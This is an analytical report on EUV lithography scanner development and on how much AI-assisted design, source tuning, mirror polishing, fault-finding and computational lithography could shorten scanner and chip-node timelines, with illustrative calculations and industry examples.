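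Their own design, proposed in September 2026, uses only two reflections in the projection optics, at an NA of up to 0.993. A repeating pattern on the mask scatters light in several separate directions. Each beam has its own pair of small flat mirrors, one to straighten it and one to aim it at the wafer. There the beams combine into an image a quarter the size of the mask pattern. In simulations, the system printed pairs of lines 6 nm wide.

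Nobody has built this design, and there is no target date. In the worked example, the image repeats every 214 nm across an area at least 10 mm wide. That might suit a memory array, but most layers of a processor do not repeat. In simulation, the lines stayed separate when the wafer was up to 5 nm out of focus, the largest error tested. By comparison, High-NA has a depth of focus of about 45 nm. The example also uses 11.2 nm light, which would need a new source and new coatings.

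| Approach | Promised date | What it would avoid | What it would still face |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLight's laser | First wafers by 2028 | Tin, debris and the collector | Steady power and uptime |
| Substrate's X-rays | Chips by 2028 | Unclear until it publishes the design | Masks, resists, speed and alignment |
| Canon's nanoimprint | On sale since 2023 | EUV light and projection optics | Defects, template wear and alignment |
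| Two-mirror optics | None | Most of the light lost in projection | Making and aligning the mirrors, focus and new masks |

### Which part of the time has shrunk

Development time so far has depended heavily on how much of the machine its maker had to create.

| Scanner | What was new to its maker | Start | Production | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion, ASML | Water and the lens around it | 2002 | 2008 | 6 |
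| High-NA EUV, ASML | Optics and faster stages | 2016 | 2026 | 10 |
| Low-NA EUV, ASML | Nearly everything | 1997 | 2018 | 21 |
| Immersion, China | Nearly everything, but with a model to copy | 2002 | 2026, first series of scanners | 24 |

Knowledge seems to shorten the early years of development most. China had a machine producing EUV light about six years after it began recruiting engineers abroad in 2019, while ASML shipped its first prototypes nine years after EUV LLC began. It is uncertain how much time China saved, because its team used salvaged parts and the AI Futures Project dates the start of its effort to either 2015 or 2021. Money helps a company survive a long project and do more of the work in parallel, as Zeiss did for High-NA.

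ASML also got High-NA from the first customer's machine into production faster, in 31 months compared with about eight years for Low-NA. It had a working source and a platform to build on, and no newcomer has yet matched that. No one has shown that more money can greatly speed up the invention of a part that does not yet exist at the required quality, as was once the case for the 250-watt source and the High-NA mirrors.

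Even immersion lithography took two or three nodes to develop. So a chipmaker that discovers it needs a new kind of scanner for its next node will not get it in time and will have to make that node with the scanners it can already buy.

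## What AI could shorten in developing a scanner

If AI could cut the development of a new scanner from ten years to three or four, a chipmaker could order one for a particular node and expect it in time. So far, researchers have used AI mainly to design optics, tune light sources and diagnose faults. They have published much less on using it to make EUV mirrors or to show that a new part will last.

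Scanner development has four parts. Engineers design the machine and simulate its behavior, and suppliers make and measure its components. ASML then assembles the machine, tests it and fixes problems. Finally, a chipmaker qualifies it, which means showing that it can make chips reliably in the company's own factory.

### Design and simulation

A lens designer has to choose the shape, thickness and spacing of every element, and improving one can spoil another. Ordinary software can refine a design but often settles on the best version of a poor starting point, so experts choose the starting point. *Neuro-inspired automated lens design* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that automates that choice. It generates many different starting designs, discards the weakest in stages and refines the rest. The paper reports "quasi-human-level performance" on complex lenses with aspheric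 surfaces, whose curves are not part of a sphere.

*LensDesigner* (2026) describes a lens-design agent built on a large language model. On a benchmark its developers created, the agent succeeded more often and worked more efficiently than earlier methods, especially on difficult lenses. EUV optics have non-spherical surfaces and a complex folded layout, in which light doubles back on itself, and the paper leaves both for future work.

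*Design of an all-facet illuminator for high NA EUV lithography exposure tool* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies AI directly to High-NA optics. The illuminator has 214 small mirrors in one array and 1,249 in another. To produce a given pattern of illumination, each of the 214 must send its light to a different mirror in the second array. Even after the designer has chosen which 214 mirrors in the second array to use, there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ ways to pair them with those in the first. A poor pairing tilts or shifts the spots of light on the mask and lights the mask unevenly.

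The researchers trained a program to choose the pairs by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a score. The score fell as the spots became more tilted or off-centre. In simulations of six illumination patterns, the light on the mask was more than 99 percent uniform.

On the four patterns that both groups tested, the new design reached 99.03 to 99.12 percent, hardly better than the 99.01 to 99.04 percent that an earlier design achieved with a conventional matching algorithm. The new illuminator also delivers 35 percent of the light, compared with 24 percent for the earlier one, but this gain came from leaving out the relay mirrors, which the researchers chose to do themselves. The program's main advantage is that it quickly produces several good pairings for a designer to choose from.

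A design that works in simulation may still perform poorly once built. *Tolerance-Aware Deep Optics* (2025) points out that AI methods for designing optics usually ignore small manufacturing errors, so the finished lens does not match the design. The shape error of an EUV mirror must not exceed 50 picometres, so a useful design program would have to account for such errors.

#### Simulating the tin plasma

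The largest recent search for better light-source settings did not use AI. Researchers in Osaka simulated more than 140,000 combinations of laser and tin target for *Optimization of EUV output by experimentally validated radiation-hydrodynamic simulations* (2026). They varied the laser's wavelength and intensity, the length and shape of its pulses, and the size of the target. The best combination, at a wavelength of 5.5 micrometres, turned 5.63 percent of the laser's energy into usable EUV light. At 2 micrometres the best result was 4.64 percent, close to the 4.4 to 4.6 percent that experiments have achieved.

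The simulations look less reliable near the wavelength of today's carbon dioxide laser, where they reached a conversion efficiency of only 4.36 percent, while real sources reach 5 to 6 percent. That result came from the longest pulse and the largest target tested at that wavelength, so a better setting may lie outside the tested range. The advantage found for shorter wavelengths could therefore be partly due to the limited range of pulses and targets tested.

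Experiments cannot yet answer the question. Ryo Yasuhara of Japan's National Institute for Fusion Science explains in EUV Litho's *2026 EUVL and Source Workshop Abstracts* (2026) that researchers have done little testing of the simulations at wavelengths of 3 to 4 micrometres because practical high-power lasers do not exist at those wavelengths.

AI would help most with simulations too slow to run 140,000 times. *Automated simulation-based design via multi-fidelity active learning and optimisation* (Crilly, Moloney and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from fusion research, where lasers compress a capsule of fuel. Two-dimensional simulations of the capsule include the instabilities that can ruin the compression, but they take much more computing than the quick one-dimensional simulations, which leave the instabilities out. The researchers trained a set of neural networks on both kinds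 of simulation, then used the networks' predictions to pick promising designs.

A similar model of the tin source could combine fast and slow simulations with measurements from real machines, but no one appears to have published one. In the proceedings of SPIE's February 2026 conference, *Optical and EUV Nanolithography XXXIX*, only one paper's title mentions machine learning, and that paper is about correcting masks. However, a paper can use machine learning without mentioning it in the title, and ASML has good commercial reasons to keep such a model private.

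### Making and measuring the parts

In a conference talk, Stammler (2026) of Zeiss shows that the company polishes and measures its mirrors repeatedly. AI might reduce the number of passes by predicting more accurately what each one would do to a mirror's surface.

*X-ray mirror figure correction using differential deposition* (2025) gives an idea of how much each round of correction can achieve without AI. The method corrects a mirror by adding material to its surface. The average error on one mirror fell from 5.52 nm to 1.34 nm and then to 0.55 nm. The best mirror reached 0.1 nm after further rounds. Another stopped improving after the third round because its surface had become contaminated, which a better calculation would not have fixed.

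If every round reduces the error by the same factor, the number of rounds is

rounds = log(starting error / target error) / log(improvement per round)

The High-NA mirror that Zeiss showed in 2021 still needed its shape error cut about 17-fold. That would take about four rounds of correction if each round halved the error. If better predictions let each round cut the error to a quarter, it would take about two. These rates are only illustrative, because Zeiss has not published its rate of improvement. Better predictions stop helping once the remaining error is too small to measure.

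The nearest published use of AI in polishing also comes from fusion research. In *Machine Learning-Enhanced Prediction of Surface Smoothness for Inertial Confinement Fusion Target Polishing*, Alexos, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023) worked with diamond-like capsules about 2 mm across. Workers polish a capsule in stages lasting up to 12 hours, and after each stage they have to take it out and measure its roughness by hand. The researchers attached a vibration sensor to the polishing machine and trained a model to estimate the roughness from the vibrations, aiming to let the operator correct the polishing while it was still running.

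The model's estimates were off by 0.42 nm on average. Fine roughness on an EUV mirror has to stay below 0.1 nm, so that error is too large to separate good mirrors from bad ones. But the model was trained on only 24 samples, because each additional one required another polishing stage and measurement. Zeiss makes hundreds of EUV mirrors a year and could train a model on much more data. Such a model would help most with mirrors Zeiss already makes, and less with the first mirror of a new size and shape, which is the one that can delay a new scanner.

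### Integration and testing

In September 2025 ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral AI, a French developer of AI models, for a stake of about 11 percent. According to ASML (2025), the two companies will explore using AI in research and development and in ASML's products. Mistral AI's *ASML and Mistral* (2026) lists the first uses as finding software problems early, tracing faults through machine logs, and writing technical documentation, all of which a language model can do without physical access to a machine.

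AI has produced its clearest result in fault-finding. In its account of a June 2026 talk, ASML (2026) reports that AI identified certain errors more than 70 percent faster in early pilots, with the same accuracy as its engineers. If diagnosis takes a quarter of the repair time, cutting it by 70 percent shortens the whole repair by only about 18 percent. The pilots were on machines in the field, for which ASML has service records. The AI would probably do less well on a prototype, which can fail in ways that no one has recorded.

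According to the same talk, AI has helped ASML's engineers explore more than 12,000 designs. ASML does not say how many of these it built or how much time the work saved.

#### Tuning the light source

The source has seven settings that affect how efficiently it makes EUV light. ASML calibrates them once, when it installs the machine, but they drift from their best values over time and after servicing. In *Inline Maximization of EUV Power*, Houtzager, de Oliveira and colleagues (2025) asked students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to find a way to keep adjusting the settings while the machine runs.

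Testing every combination would be impractical because the best values would change before the tests were finished. Five values for each of the seven settings give 78,125 combinations, which would take 54 days to test at one minute each.

One method they suggest is Bayesian optimisation. The program tries a few settings, then fits a model that predicts the power at the others and how uncertain each prediction is. It next tries a setting where the predicted power is very good or the prediction is very uncertain, adds the result to the model, and repeats. A well-chosen sequence can get close to the best setting in far fewer tests. The students' program also had to cope with noisy measurements and avoid any setting that would cause a large drop in power, because a factory might be making chips at the time.

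The project brief is a proposal and contains no results. But ASML says it now uses AI to calibrate the source with less trial and error, and that early tests increased the power reaching wafers at one customer. ASML gives no figure for the increase.

Data for this kind of work can be scarce. Cameras photograph the tin targets as they fly past, but ASML doesn't usually keep the pictures because they take up too much storage. Houtzager, de Oliveira and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Tin Target Images*, supplied about 6,000 images for an earlier student project. A source firing 60,000 times a second uses that many targets in a tenth of a second. According to UCSB's *Electrical Engineering* page, which describes a related project, running the machinery costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, even for ASML's own teams.

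AI may also help to control other parts of the scanner. ASML's patent filing *EP 4650872 A3*, by Arie van den Brink and Roy Werkman, describes a trained model that first estimates how an actuator should move to correct an exposure. A conventional calculation then refines the estimate within a fixed time. The filing does not demonstrate that this method works better than existing ones.

### Qualification at the chipmaker

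A chipmaker's own use of AI could speed up parts of qualification, but the scanner still has to run for long enough to reveal rare faults. Suppose that a certain fault strikes at random, on average once every M hours. The chance that a machine runs for t hours without it is

chance of no fault = e^(−t/M)

If a fault occurs on average once every 1,000 hours, a machine has about a 5 percent chance of running for 3,000 hours without it. A chipmaker that wants to be 95 percent sure the fault is rarer than that therefore needs 3,000 hours without the fault, which would take about four months on one machine but could take less than two weeks on ten.

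Parts that wear out are harder to test by running several machines at once for a short time. If a component always fails after 5,000 hours, it will not fail in any of ten machines run for 300 hours each. Engineers can look for early signs of wear and estimate how long the part will last, and AI may well improve those estimates. But it would need data from parts that had worn out in the same way, and no such data exists for a new material or design.

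### How much time a ten-year programme could save

The following illustrative example assumes that a new scanner takes ten years to develop and that each stage begins when the previous one ends. In the second row, AI makes design five times faster. In the third, it also halves the number of times engineers have to build something, test it and try again.

| | Design | Making optics | Integration | Qualification | Total |
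|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 3 years | 3 years | 2 years | 2 years | 10 years |
| Faster design | 0.6 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7.6 |
| Faster design and half the rounds | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 5.1 |

Faster design saves 2.4 years, and an AI that could design the whole scanner instantly would save only 0.6 years more. Halving the number of rounds of building and testing saves 2.5 years.

Within a single stage, too, cutting the number of rounds can save more time than speeding up the analysis. Suppose the three years of making optics consist of six rounds, each with one month of analysis and five months of polishing, coating and measuring. If AI does the analysis ten times faster, the stage shrinks from 36 months to just under 31. If it spends the full month on analysis but gets the mirror right in three rounds, the stage takes 18 months. Because each round takes six months, it would be worth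 letting the AI think for longer if that saved a round.

AI can remove a round of testing only if its prediction is accurate enough for engineers to act on without running the test. The prediction's accuracy therefore matters much more than how quickly AI produces it.

Real projects are more complicated than the example. About five years passed between the choice of the High-NA optical design and the start of mirror production, but ASML and Zeiss also had to agree on funding and construct buildings during that time, so faster design software could not have reduced the five years to one. Where stages overlap, shortening one may not shorten the project.

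### The case for much faster development

ASML and Mistral both expect AI to speed up development. In ASML's account, Arnaud Hubaux, who leads the company's AI strategy, described AI as a way to finish design cycles sooner, handle more complexity and solve problems more effectively. He also said it was there to support engineers, "not replace them". Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told ASML that the partnership would accelerate progress in chips and AI. Neither estimated the time saved.

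In a more ambitious version of the argument, AI does much of the development itself. It could choose better experiments, so engineers need fewer of them, and pursue many designs at once. It could also direct robots that work overnight and start each test as soon as the last one ends.

The most promising use of AI is designing better experiments, because this could reduce the number of development rounds. Bayesian optimisation already does this for problems with a few settings. An AI that also understood the physics could rule out whole approaches, such as xenon light sources.

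Running designs in parallel costs more in a laboratory than on a computer because each design needs its own test stand. If four source designs each need six months of testing, one stand takes two years to test them all, while four stands take six months. AI could supply the designs and analyse the results, but someone would still have to pay for the stands. Robots would save time where machines now sit idle between steps, but they would save less in mirror polishing, which Zeiss already does with robots.

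Recent measurements of AI doing research come mostly from software, where an experiment may take minutes or hours and an AI can start it without help. Those measurements are good evidence that AI can propose experiments and interpret the results, but weaker evidence of how well it would develop a scanner's mirrors. An agent that waits six months for each result has fewer chances to learn from its mistakes, so it has to be right much more often than one that runs a hundred experiments in a week.

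### The case that physical work sets the limit

Sceptics point to the companies that make the parts. TechSpot's *ASML says AI's effect on chipmaking will unfold* (2026) counts about 200 main suppliers for EUV and roughly 2,000 companies in the wider supply chain, and argues that ASML can't expand just by spending more on assembly plants. In *Zeiss dismisses bottleneck concerns*, van Gerven (2026) notes that EUV mirrors take months to make, that production is hard to scale up, and that Zeiss has held back scanner output before. Zeiss replied that it can meet the rising demand and expand further if necessary.

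Most of this concerns how many scanners ASML can make, not how soon it can finish a new one. The two are connected when a prototype needs the same polishing machines and skilled workers as scanners that customers have already ordered. Even then, ASML could give the prototype priority, though it would lose some sales.

The 2-micrometre laser is stronger evidence for the sceptics. Solid-state lasers at this wavelength could use less electricity and take up less space than carbon dioxide lasers. Tobias Heuermann of Active Fiber Systems and his colleagues cite simulations from 2020 and an experiment from 2023 that support the idea, in EUV Litho's abstracts. In 2026 the best fibre lasers of this type produce a little over 1 kilowatt each, while the 250-watt EUV source of 2017 already needed 21.5 kilowatts of laser power on the tin. Six years after the simulations, engineers are still working on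 a laser that is powerful enough.

Some of that wait may reflect a lack of urgency, because the established lasers keep improving. Trumpf is developing a 2-micrometre system, but it has also built a new carbon dioxide laser for ASML's next generation of scanners. Trumpf (2025) reported that it had recently tested this laser for the first time and would begin series production in 2026. AI could also speed up laser research, though the computing project Trumpf has publicised in this area concerns quantum computers. Tom's Hardware's *EUV laser-maker Trumpf explores quantum computing to improve laser tech* reports that the German government is supporting that project with about €1.8 million.

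### Whether better prediction would have shortened EUV's delay

Better predictions might have saved time on two of the problems that held up the EUV light source: how to shape the tin before the main laser pulse, and how to keep tin off the collector mirror.

#### The pre-pulse

If a model had led engineers in 2013 to replace flat discs of tin with the loose clouds they adopted later, the source could have turned 6 percent of the laser's energy into EUV light instead of 2.5 percent. That year's laboratory source would then have produced about 120 watts instead of 50.

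A 120-watt source is enough for about 71 wafers an hour, by the calculation used earlier for ASML's sources. A scanner at that speed would have to run 88 percent of the time to process the 1,500 wafers a day that van den Brink considered typical for volume production. That speed would have been almost good enough, and laboratories did not report much more than 120 watts until 2015 or 2016. Knowing the right target shape in 2013 might therefore have saved one or two years. It would not have prevented the whole delay, because engineers also needed a stronger and steadier laser.

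Probably no one could have made the prediction at the time. *Plasma Propulsion of a Metallic Micro-droplet and its Deformation upon Laser Impact* (2016) describes the response of liquid-metal droplets to laser pulses as "unexplored" until then. That October, LLNL's *Extreme EUV for Chip Manufacturing* (2016) announced that Lawrence Livermore and ASML could now simulate the plasmas such pulses create. They wanted to test ways to raise efficiency and power and reduce debris, but trial and error had already brought laboratory sources to 210 watts.

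Simulating the pre-pulse is still difficult. *A radiation two-phase flow model for simulating plasma-liquid interactions* (2026) presents a new method and applies it to a 50-micrometre droplet, which flattens and curves away from the laser. The Osaka simulations avoid this step by starting with tin that has already spread into a uniform cloud. An AI in 2013 would have had no good simulations and few measurements to learn from, so it would have had to choose experiments well while engineers collected the data.

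Progress since 2016 doesn't show an obvious benefit from simulation either. The power of EUV light sources in the laboratory rose from 30 watts to 250 in roughly the five years before July 2017, then took about five more years to double. But raising the power may have become harder, and chipmakers needed it less urgently once EUV was in production.

#### The collector mirror

Contamination mattered because a scanner has to stop while engineers replace the mirror. Suppose they replace the mirror once it has lost 10 percent of its reflectivity, and the source otherwise fires continuously. In the NXE:3300B, the mirror would last 93 hours and take 120 hours to replace, so the scanner would be stopped more than half the time. In the later NXE:3400B, it would last 370 hours and take 28 hours to replace. The table shows the effects of slower contamination and quicker replacement separately.

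| | Replacement takes 120 hours | Replacement takes 28 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror loses 0.6% per billion pulses | 44% available | 77% available |
| Mirror loses 0.15% per billion pulses | 76% available | 93% available |

A model of how tin and hydrogen move through the chamber might have helped engineers slow the contamination. But the experiments it would have replaced were fairly short, since at these rates a mirror shows measurable damage within days. The model would also have needed basic data that researchers are still collecting. For example, a 2026 paper in SPIE's proceedings reports measurements of how stannane, the gas that carries tin away from the mirror, spreads through hydrogen.

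By this estimate, making the collector mirror quicker to replace did about as much for the scanner's availability as keeping the mirror clean. Faster replacement was a mechanical problem that a better model of the plasma would not have solved. Contamination was also not the main cause of EUV's delay, since a scanner with a perfectly clean collector in 2011 would still have had a 10-watt source.

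## Whether faster learning in the fab would bring nodes forward

AI could shorten the chipmaker's process learning even if scanners arrive no sooner. How much earlier a node would then arrive depends mostly on how much of that learning requires the new scanner.

### When learning time adds to scanner time

Suppose a node needs three years of process learning and a new scanner, which arrives at the start of 2027. If engineers can learn nothing useful without the scanner, the node arrives at the start of 2030. Halving the learning time would bring it forward to mid-2028.

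Now suppose they can do all the learning on machines they already own and would finish in mid-2026. The node still has to wait for the scanner, so it arrives at the start of 2027 however quickly they learn.

The table adds two other possibilities and shows what an earlier scanner would do in each case.

| How the three years of learning fit in | Node arrives | With learning halved | With the scanner a year earlier |
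|---|---|---|---|
| All of it needs the new scanner | Start of 2030 | Mid-2028 | Start of 2029 |
| Half ends in mid-2025, and half needs the new scanner | Mid-2028 | Autumn 2027 | Mid-2027 |
| None needs the new scanner, and it ends in mid-2026 | Start of 2027 | Start of 2027 | Mid-2026 |
| None needs the new scanner, and it starts in 2026 | Start of 2029 | Mid-2027 | Start of 2029 |

AI can only shorten work that engineers have not yet done. In the first row, if the AI became available at the start of 2028, two years of learning would remain. Halving that time would bring the node forward by one year instead of eighteen months.

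### What chipmakers could learn before High-NA arrived

High-NA falls near the second row. imec's *Preparing High NA EUV for high-volume manufacturing* (2024) describes how the research centre and its suppliers prepared resists, masks, etching, inspection methods and mask-correction software before the scanner was available. Some learning can start even earlier, and imec is already simulating whether Hyper-NA would leave enough depth of focus.

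The preparation seems to have worked, because some of the first wafers exposed on the prototype had lines only 10 nm wide. But imec still needed the scanner to measure how much the line widths varied, how many defects appeared and how much depth of focus the process had in practice. For contact holes, the industry's target was one defect in a million. Engineers would have to inspect about three million holes without finding a defect to be 95 percent sure that the defect rate was below that target. A scanner can print that many holes on a tiny area of a wafer, so most of the time goes into inspecting them and fixing any problems found. AI could help with both, but only once there are wafers to inspect.

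imec had printed lines at a 20 nm pitch by July 2024. It took until 2025 to turn lines at that pitch into metal wires with a usable yield, as imec reported in February 2026. Depth of focus, random defects and stitching were still on its list of problems at that point. Much of this later work concerned etching and metal, which don't use the scanner directly, but engineers needed wafers that the scanner had printed.

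The shared High-NA laboratory in Veldhoven came too late to give Intel much of a head start, since Intel had finished installing its first machine two months before the laboratory opened in June 2024. SK hynix installed its own scanner in September 2025, so the laboratory could have given it access up to 15 months earlier, though on a shared machine.

Intel took 27 months to get from an installed scanner to a product, but it had a fully tested production model for only the last seven. If Intel needed that model for production, faster learning could have saved at most seven months. Otherwise, halving the 27 months would have saved more than a year. Either way, faster learning would not have brought 18A forward, because Intel could make the same layers with Low-NA scanners.

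### When the scanner is already in the factory

Low-NA scanners have been on sale for years, so the last row of the table applies to a chipmaker developing a node for them. One example is Rapidus, a Japanese start-up that wants to mass-produce 2 nm chips in 2027. Shilov (2026), in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, reports that the company has made working transistors but is having trouble combining them into memory cells. Its 2027 date is now at risk. Getting its EUV scanners a year earlier might have given Rapidus more time to practise. A better scanner would probably not solve this problem, but faster learning might.

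TSMC's A14 also uses Low-NA scanners. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), C.C. Wei told investors that it now takes five to seven years to develop such a node, build the capacity and ramp up production, and that "there are no shortcuts." A14 test chips had already reached close to 90 percent of their performance target, and yield on a test memory was at a similar percentage. TSMC plans trial production in 2027.

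Some of the remaining learning can't start until the factory is built. Kwon (2026), in *대만 TSMC, 내년 4월 '1.4나노 반도체' 시험생산...6개월 단축*, reports that construction of TSMC's A14 factory is about six months ahead of schedule. The first of its four buildings should be finished in April 2027, which lets TSMC begin trial production and yield work there sooner. TSMC's official date for volume production is still 2028, so it may be keeping the extra months as a margin, or it may start earlier in 2028.

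#### What it would take to halve the learning

Suppose three years of learning consist of nine rounds of experiments, each with three months in the factory and one month of analysis. If AI made the analysis instant, the nine rounds would take 27 months instead of 36. To halve the original 36 months, AI would also have to cut the number of rounds from nine to six.

Instant analysis alone would move the node's arrival from the start of 2030 to spring 2029. Reaching mid-2028 would also require fewer rounds. Better scheduling could help too, by reducing the time wafers spend waiting between machines.

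TSMC is using AI and graphics processors for most of these jobs. According to NVIDIA (2026), which supplies the processors and software, chemistry simulations for new materials now run 50 times faster on average. Machine-learning models also draw on hundreds of thousands of process settings, recorded over thousands of steps, to reduce variation between wafers. Other programs schedule the factory's work and sort defects. NVIDIA gives no figures for the improvement in variation, scheduling or defect detection, or for how many rounds of testing TSMC has avoided. Even with faster simulations, a promising material still has to be tested in the factory.

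### How computational lithography works

AI might also help a chipmaker do more with the scanners it has. A scanner's optics collect only some of the light that spreads out from the mask, so the image loses fine detail. Corners come out rounded, lines come out too short, and nearby shapes can merge. Computational lithography calculates how to distort the mask's pattern so that the blurred image has the right shape.

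In optical proximity correction, which chipmakers already use to lower k1, software simulates how the scanner and resist would print the designer's pattern. It compares the result with the target, moves the edges of the mask shapes and runs the simulation again. Inverse lithography, a more demanding method, starts from the desired image and works back to the best mask, which often has curved shapes.

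A typical set of masks can take 30 million or more hours of processor time, according to eeNews Europe. That is about a month on 40,000 processors running continuously.

#### Faster computation

NVIDIA's cuLitho software moves these calculations to graphics processors. In tests with TSMC, it sped up the calculation of curved masks 45-fold and that of conventional masks nearly 60-fold, according to Design & Reuse's *TSMC and Synopsys Bring Breakthrough NVIDIA Computational Lithography Platform to Production* (2024). NVIDIA later added a generative AI model that roughly doubled the speed of the process. The model generates a nearly correct mask design, and conventional physics software works out the final version, so it can correct the model's mistakes before anyone makes the mask.

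NVIDIA's June 2026 figure for TSMC is much smaller, a 20 to 50 percent improvement in cost-effectiveness or cycle time over ordinary processors at the same cost of ownership. The two sets of figures probably measure different things. A graphics system can be dozens of times faster than an ordinary one but also cost far more, so the gain for the same spending is smaller. The 2026 figure is more useful to a company with a fixed budget.

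TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA cuLitho Computational Lithography Platform is Moving to Production at TSMC* repeats NVIDIA's description of this calculation as traditionally a "bottleneck" in introducing new nodes. If the calculation takes a month, a reduction of 20 to 50 percent saves roughly six to 16 days. Even if engineers had to recalculate the whole set four times, one after another, the total saving would be between 25 days and two months. But they may need to revise only a few layers, and a chipmaker in a hurry can split the work among more processors. The extra processors would cost little compared with a late node.

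#### Finer printing

A chipmaker can also use the extra computing power to calculate better masks instead of finishing sooner. This could let it print reliably at a lower k1, but better software can't take dense lines below the limit of 0.25. Below that, the optics collect only one of the beams that the pattern sends out, and at least two have to overlap to form an image of the lines.

The resolution formula shows what k1 each scanner would need to print wires of a given pitch in one exposure.

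| Wire pitch | Where it appears | k1 needed with Low-NA | k1 needed with High-NA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 nm | Intel's 18A | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| 26 nm | ASML's advertised limit for Low-NA | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| 24 nm | imec's proposed first use of High-NA | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| 20 nm | imec's A14 and A10 designs | 0.24 | 0.41 |

Better masks could make the most difference between 26 nm and about 20.5 nm, the limit for Low-NA. At 24 nm, they might allow a chipmaker to use one exposure instead of two, although imec expected Low-NA to need multi-patterning there. At 20 nm, Low-NA could not print the lines in one exposure, even with unlimited computing. imec estimates that the most critical wiring layers in its A14 and A10 designs would need three or four masks with Low-NA but only one with High-NA. TSMC's A14 shares a name with imec's design but may have different dimensions.

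When a layer needs several masks, software can still help by dividing the pattern among them and correcting each one. If it reduced four masks to three, the chipmaker would save an exposure and the processing that goes with it, and each round of learning would be slightly shorter.

Curved shapes may also make chips denser without finer lines. imec found that using them in the basic building blocks of a circuit could reduce the blocks' area by 20 percent, even with the lowest wires further apart, so 25 percent more blocks would fit in the same space. For comparison, TSMC promises nearly 20 percent higher chip density from N2 to A14, although its figure covers a whole chip. imec has shown that High-NA can print curved designs, but Low-NA may not print them as well.

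Lowering k1 has usually had drawbacks. According to imec, chip designers in the mid-to-late 2000s gave up wires that ran in two directions on the same critical layer so that immersion scanners could print finer patterns. Connecting neighbouring wires then required an extra layer, which made the chip more expensive and the electrical path longer.

#### An earlier node

Improving what an old scanner can do brings a node forward only if the node would otherwise have to wait for a new scanner. TSMC has already scheduled its nodes through 2029 without High-NA, so better masks are more likely to help it keep those dates, or make the chips cheaper, than to move the dates forward. Better masks could also make High-NA less attractive when TSMC starts using it in 2030, much as continued improvements to 248 nm scanners made 193 nm lithography less attractive.

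### Whether AI has brought a node forward

No chipmaker appears to have published evidence that AI made a node arrive earlier. The closest candidate is Intel's 14A. Mangalam (2026), in *Intel just pulled its 14A production schedule forward by a year*, reports that volume production will start in 2028 instead of 2029. But in Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026), chief executive Lip-Bu Tan attributed the decision to progress with outside customers and stronger demand for Intel's own products. He said trial production was "on track" for the second half of 2027, so Intel seems mainly to have decided to spend money on capacity sooner.

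Intel seems to be learning faster. Tan said that defect density and transistor performance on 14A were ahead of 18A's at the same stage of development. In the same remarks he described an "AI-first" approach throughout Intel's operations, but he did not link it to 14A. Experience is another plausible reason for the improvement, because Intel introduced a new transistor and moved the power wiring to the back of the chip with 18A, and its engineers have now worked with both. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected* quotes the chief financial officer as saying "we have not seen this performance since 22nm". Intel introduced that node in 2011, so it has learned this quickly before without today's AI.

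TSMC has published more about how it uses AI, but none of its figures are about when a node arrives. Wei said in NVIDIA's June announcement that AI was strengthening TSMC's technology leadership and manufacturing, six weeks before he made his remark about shortcuts.

TSMC is also preparing an AI Design Kit, which should speed up chip development as nodes become more complex, according to *TSMC gives a sneap peak at AI Design Kit* (Shilov, 2026). The kit is for customers who design chips, not for the engineers who develop the process. Faster design could bring a node forward if customers were running late, because a node cannot arrive without a chip to sell. But Wei said in July that customers' work on new A14 designs was ahead of schedule.

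AI could still be helping in ways that launch dates don't show. Wei says leading-edge technology keeps getting more complex. A node that arrives on time might therefore have been late without AI. A chipmaker might also use faster learning to attempt a denser process instead of launching sooner. Better evidence would be how many rounds of test wafers engineers needed to reach a given yield on two similar nodes, one developed with AI and one without. Chipmakers probably have these figures, but they rarely publish even their yields.
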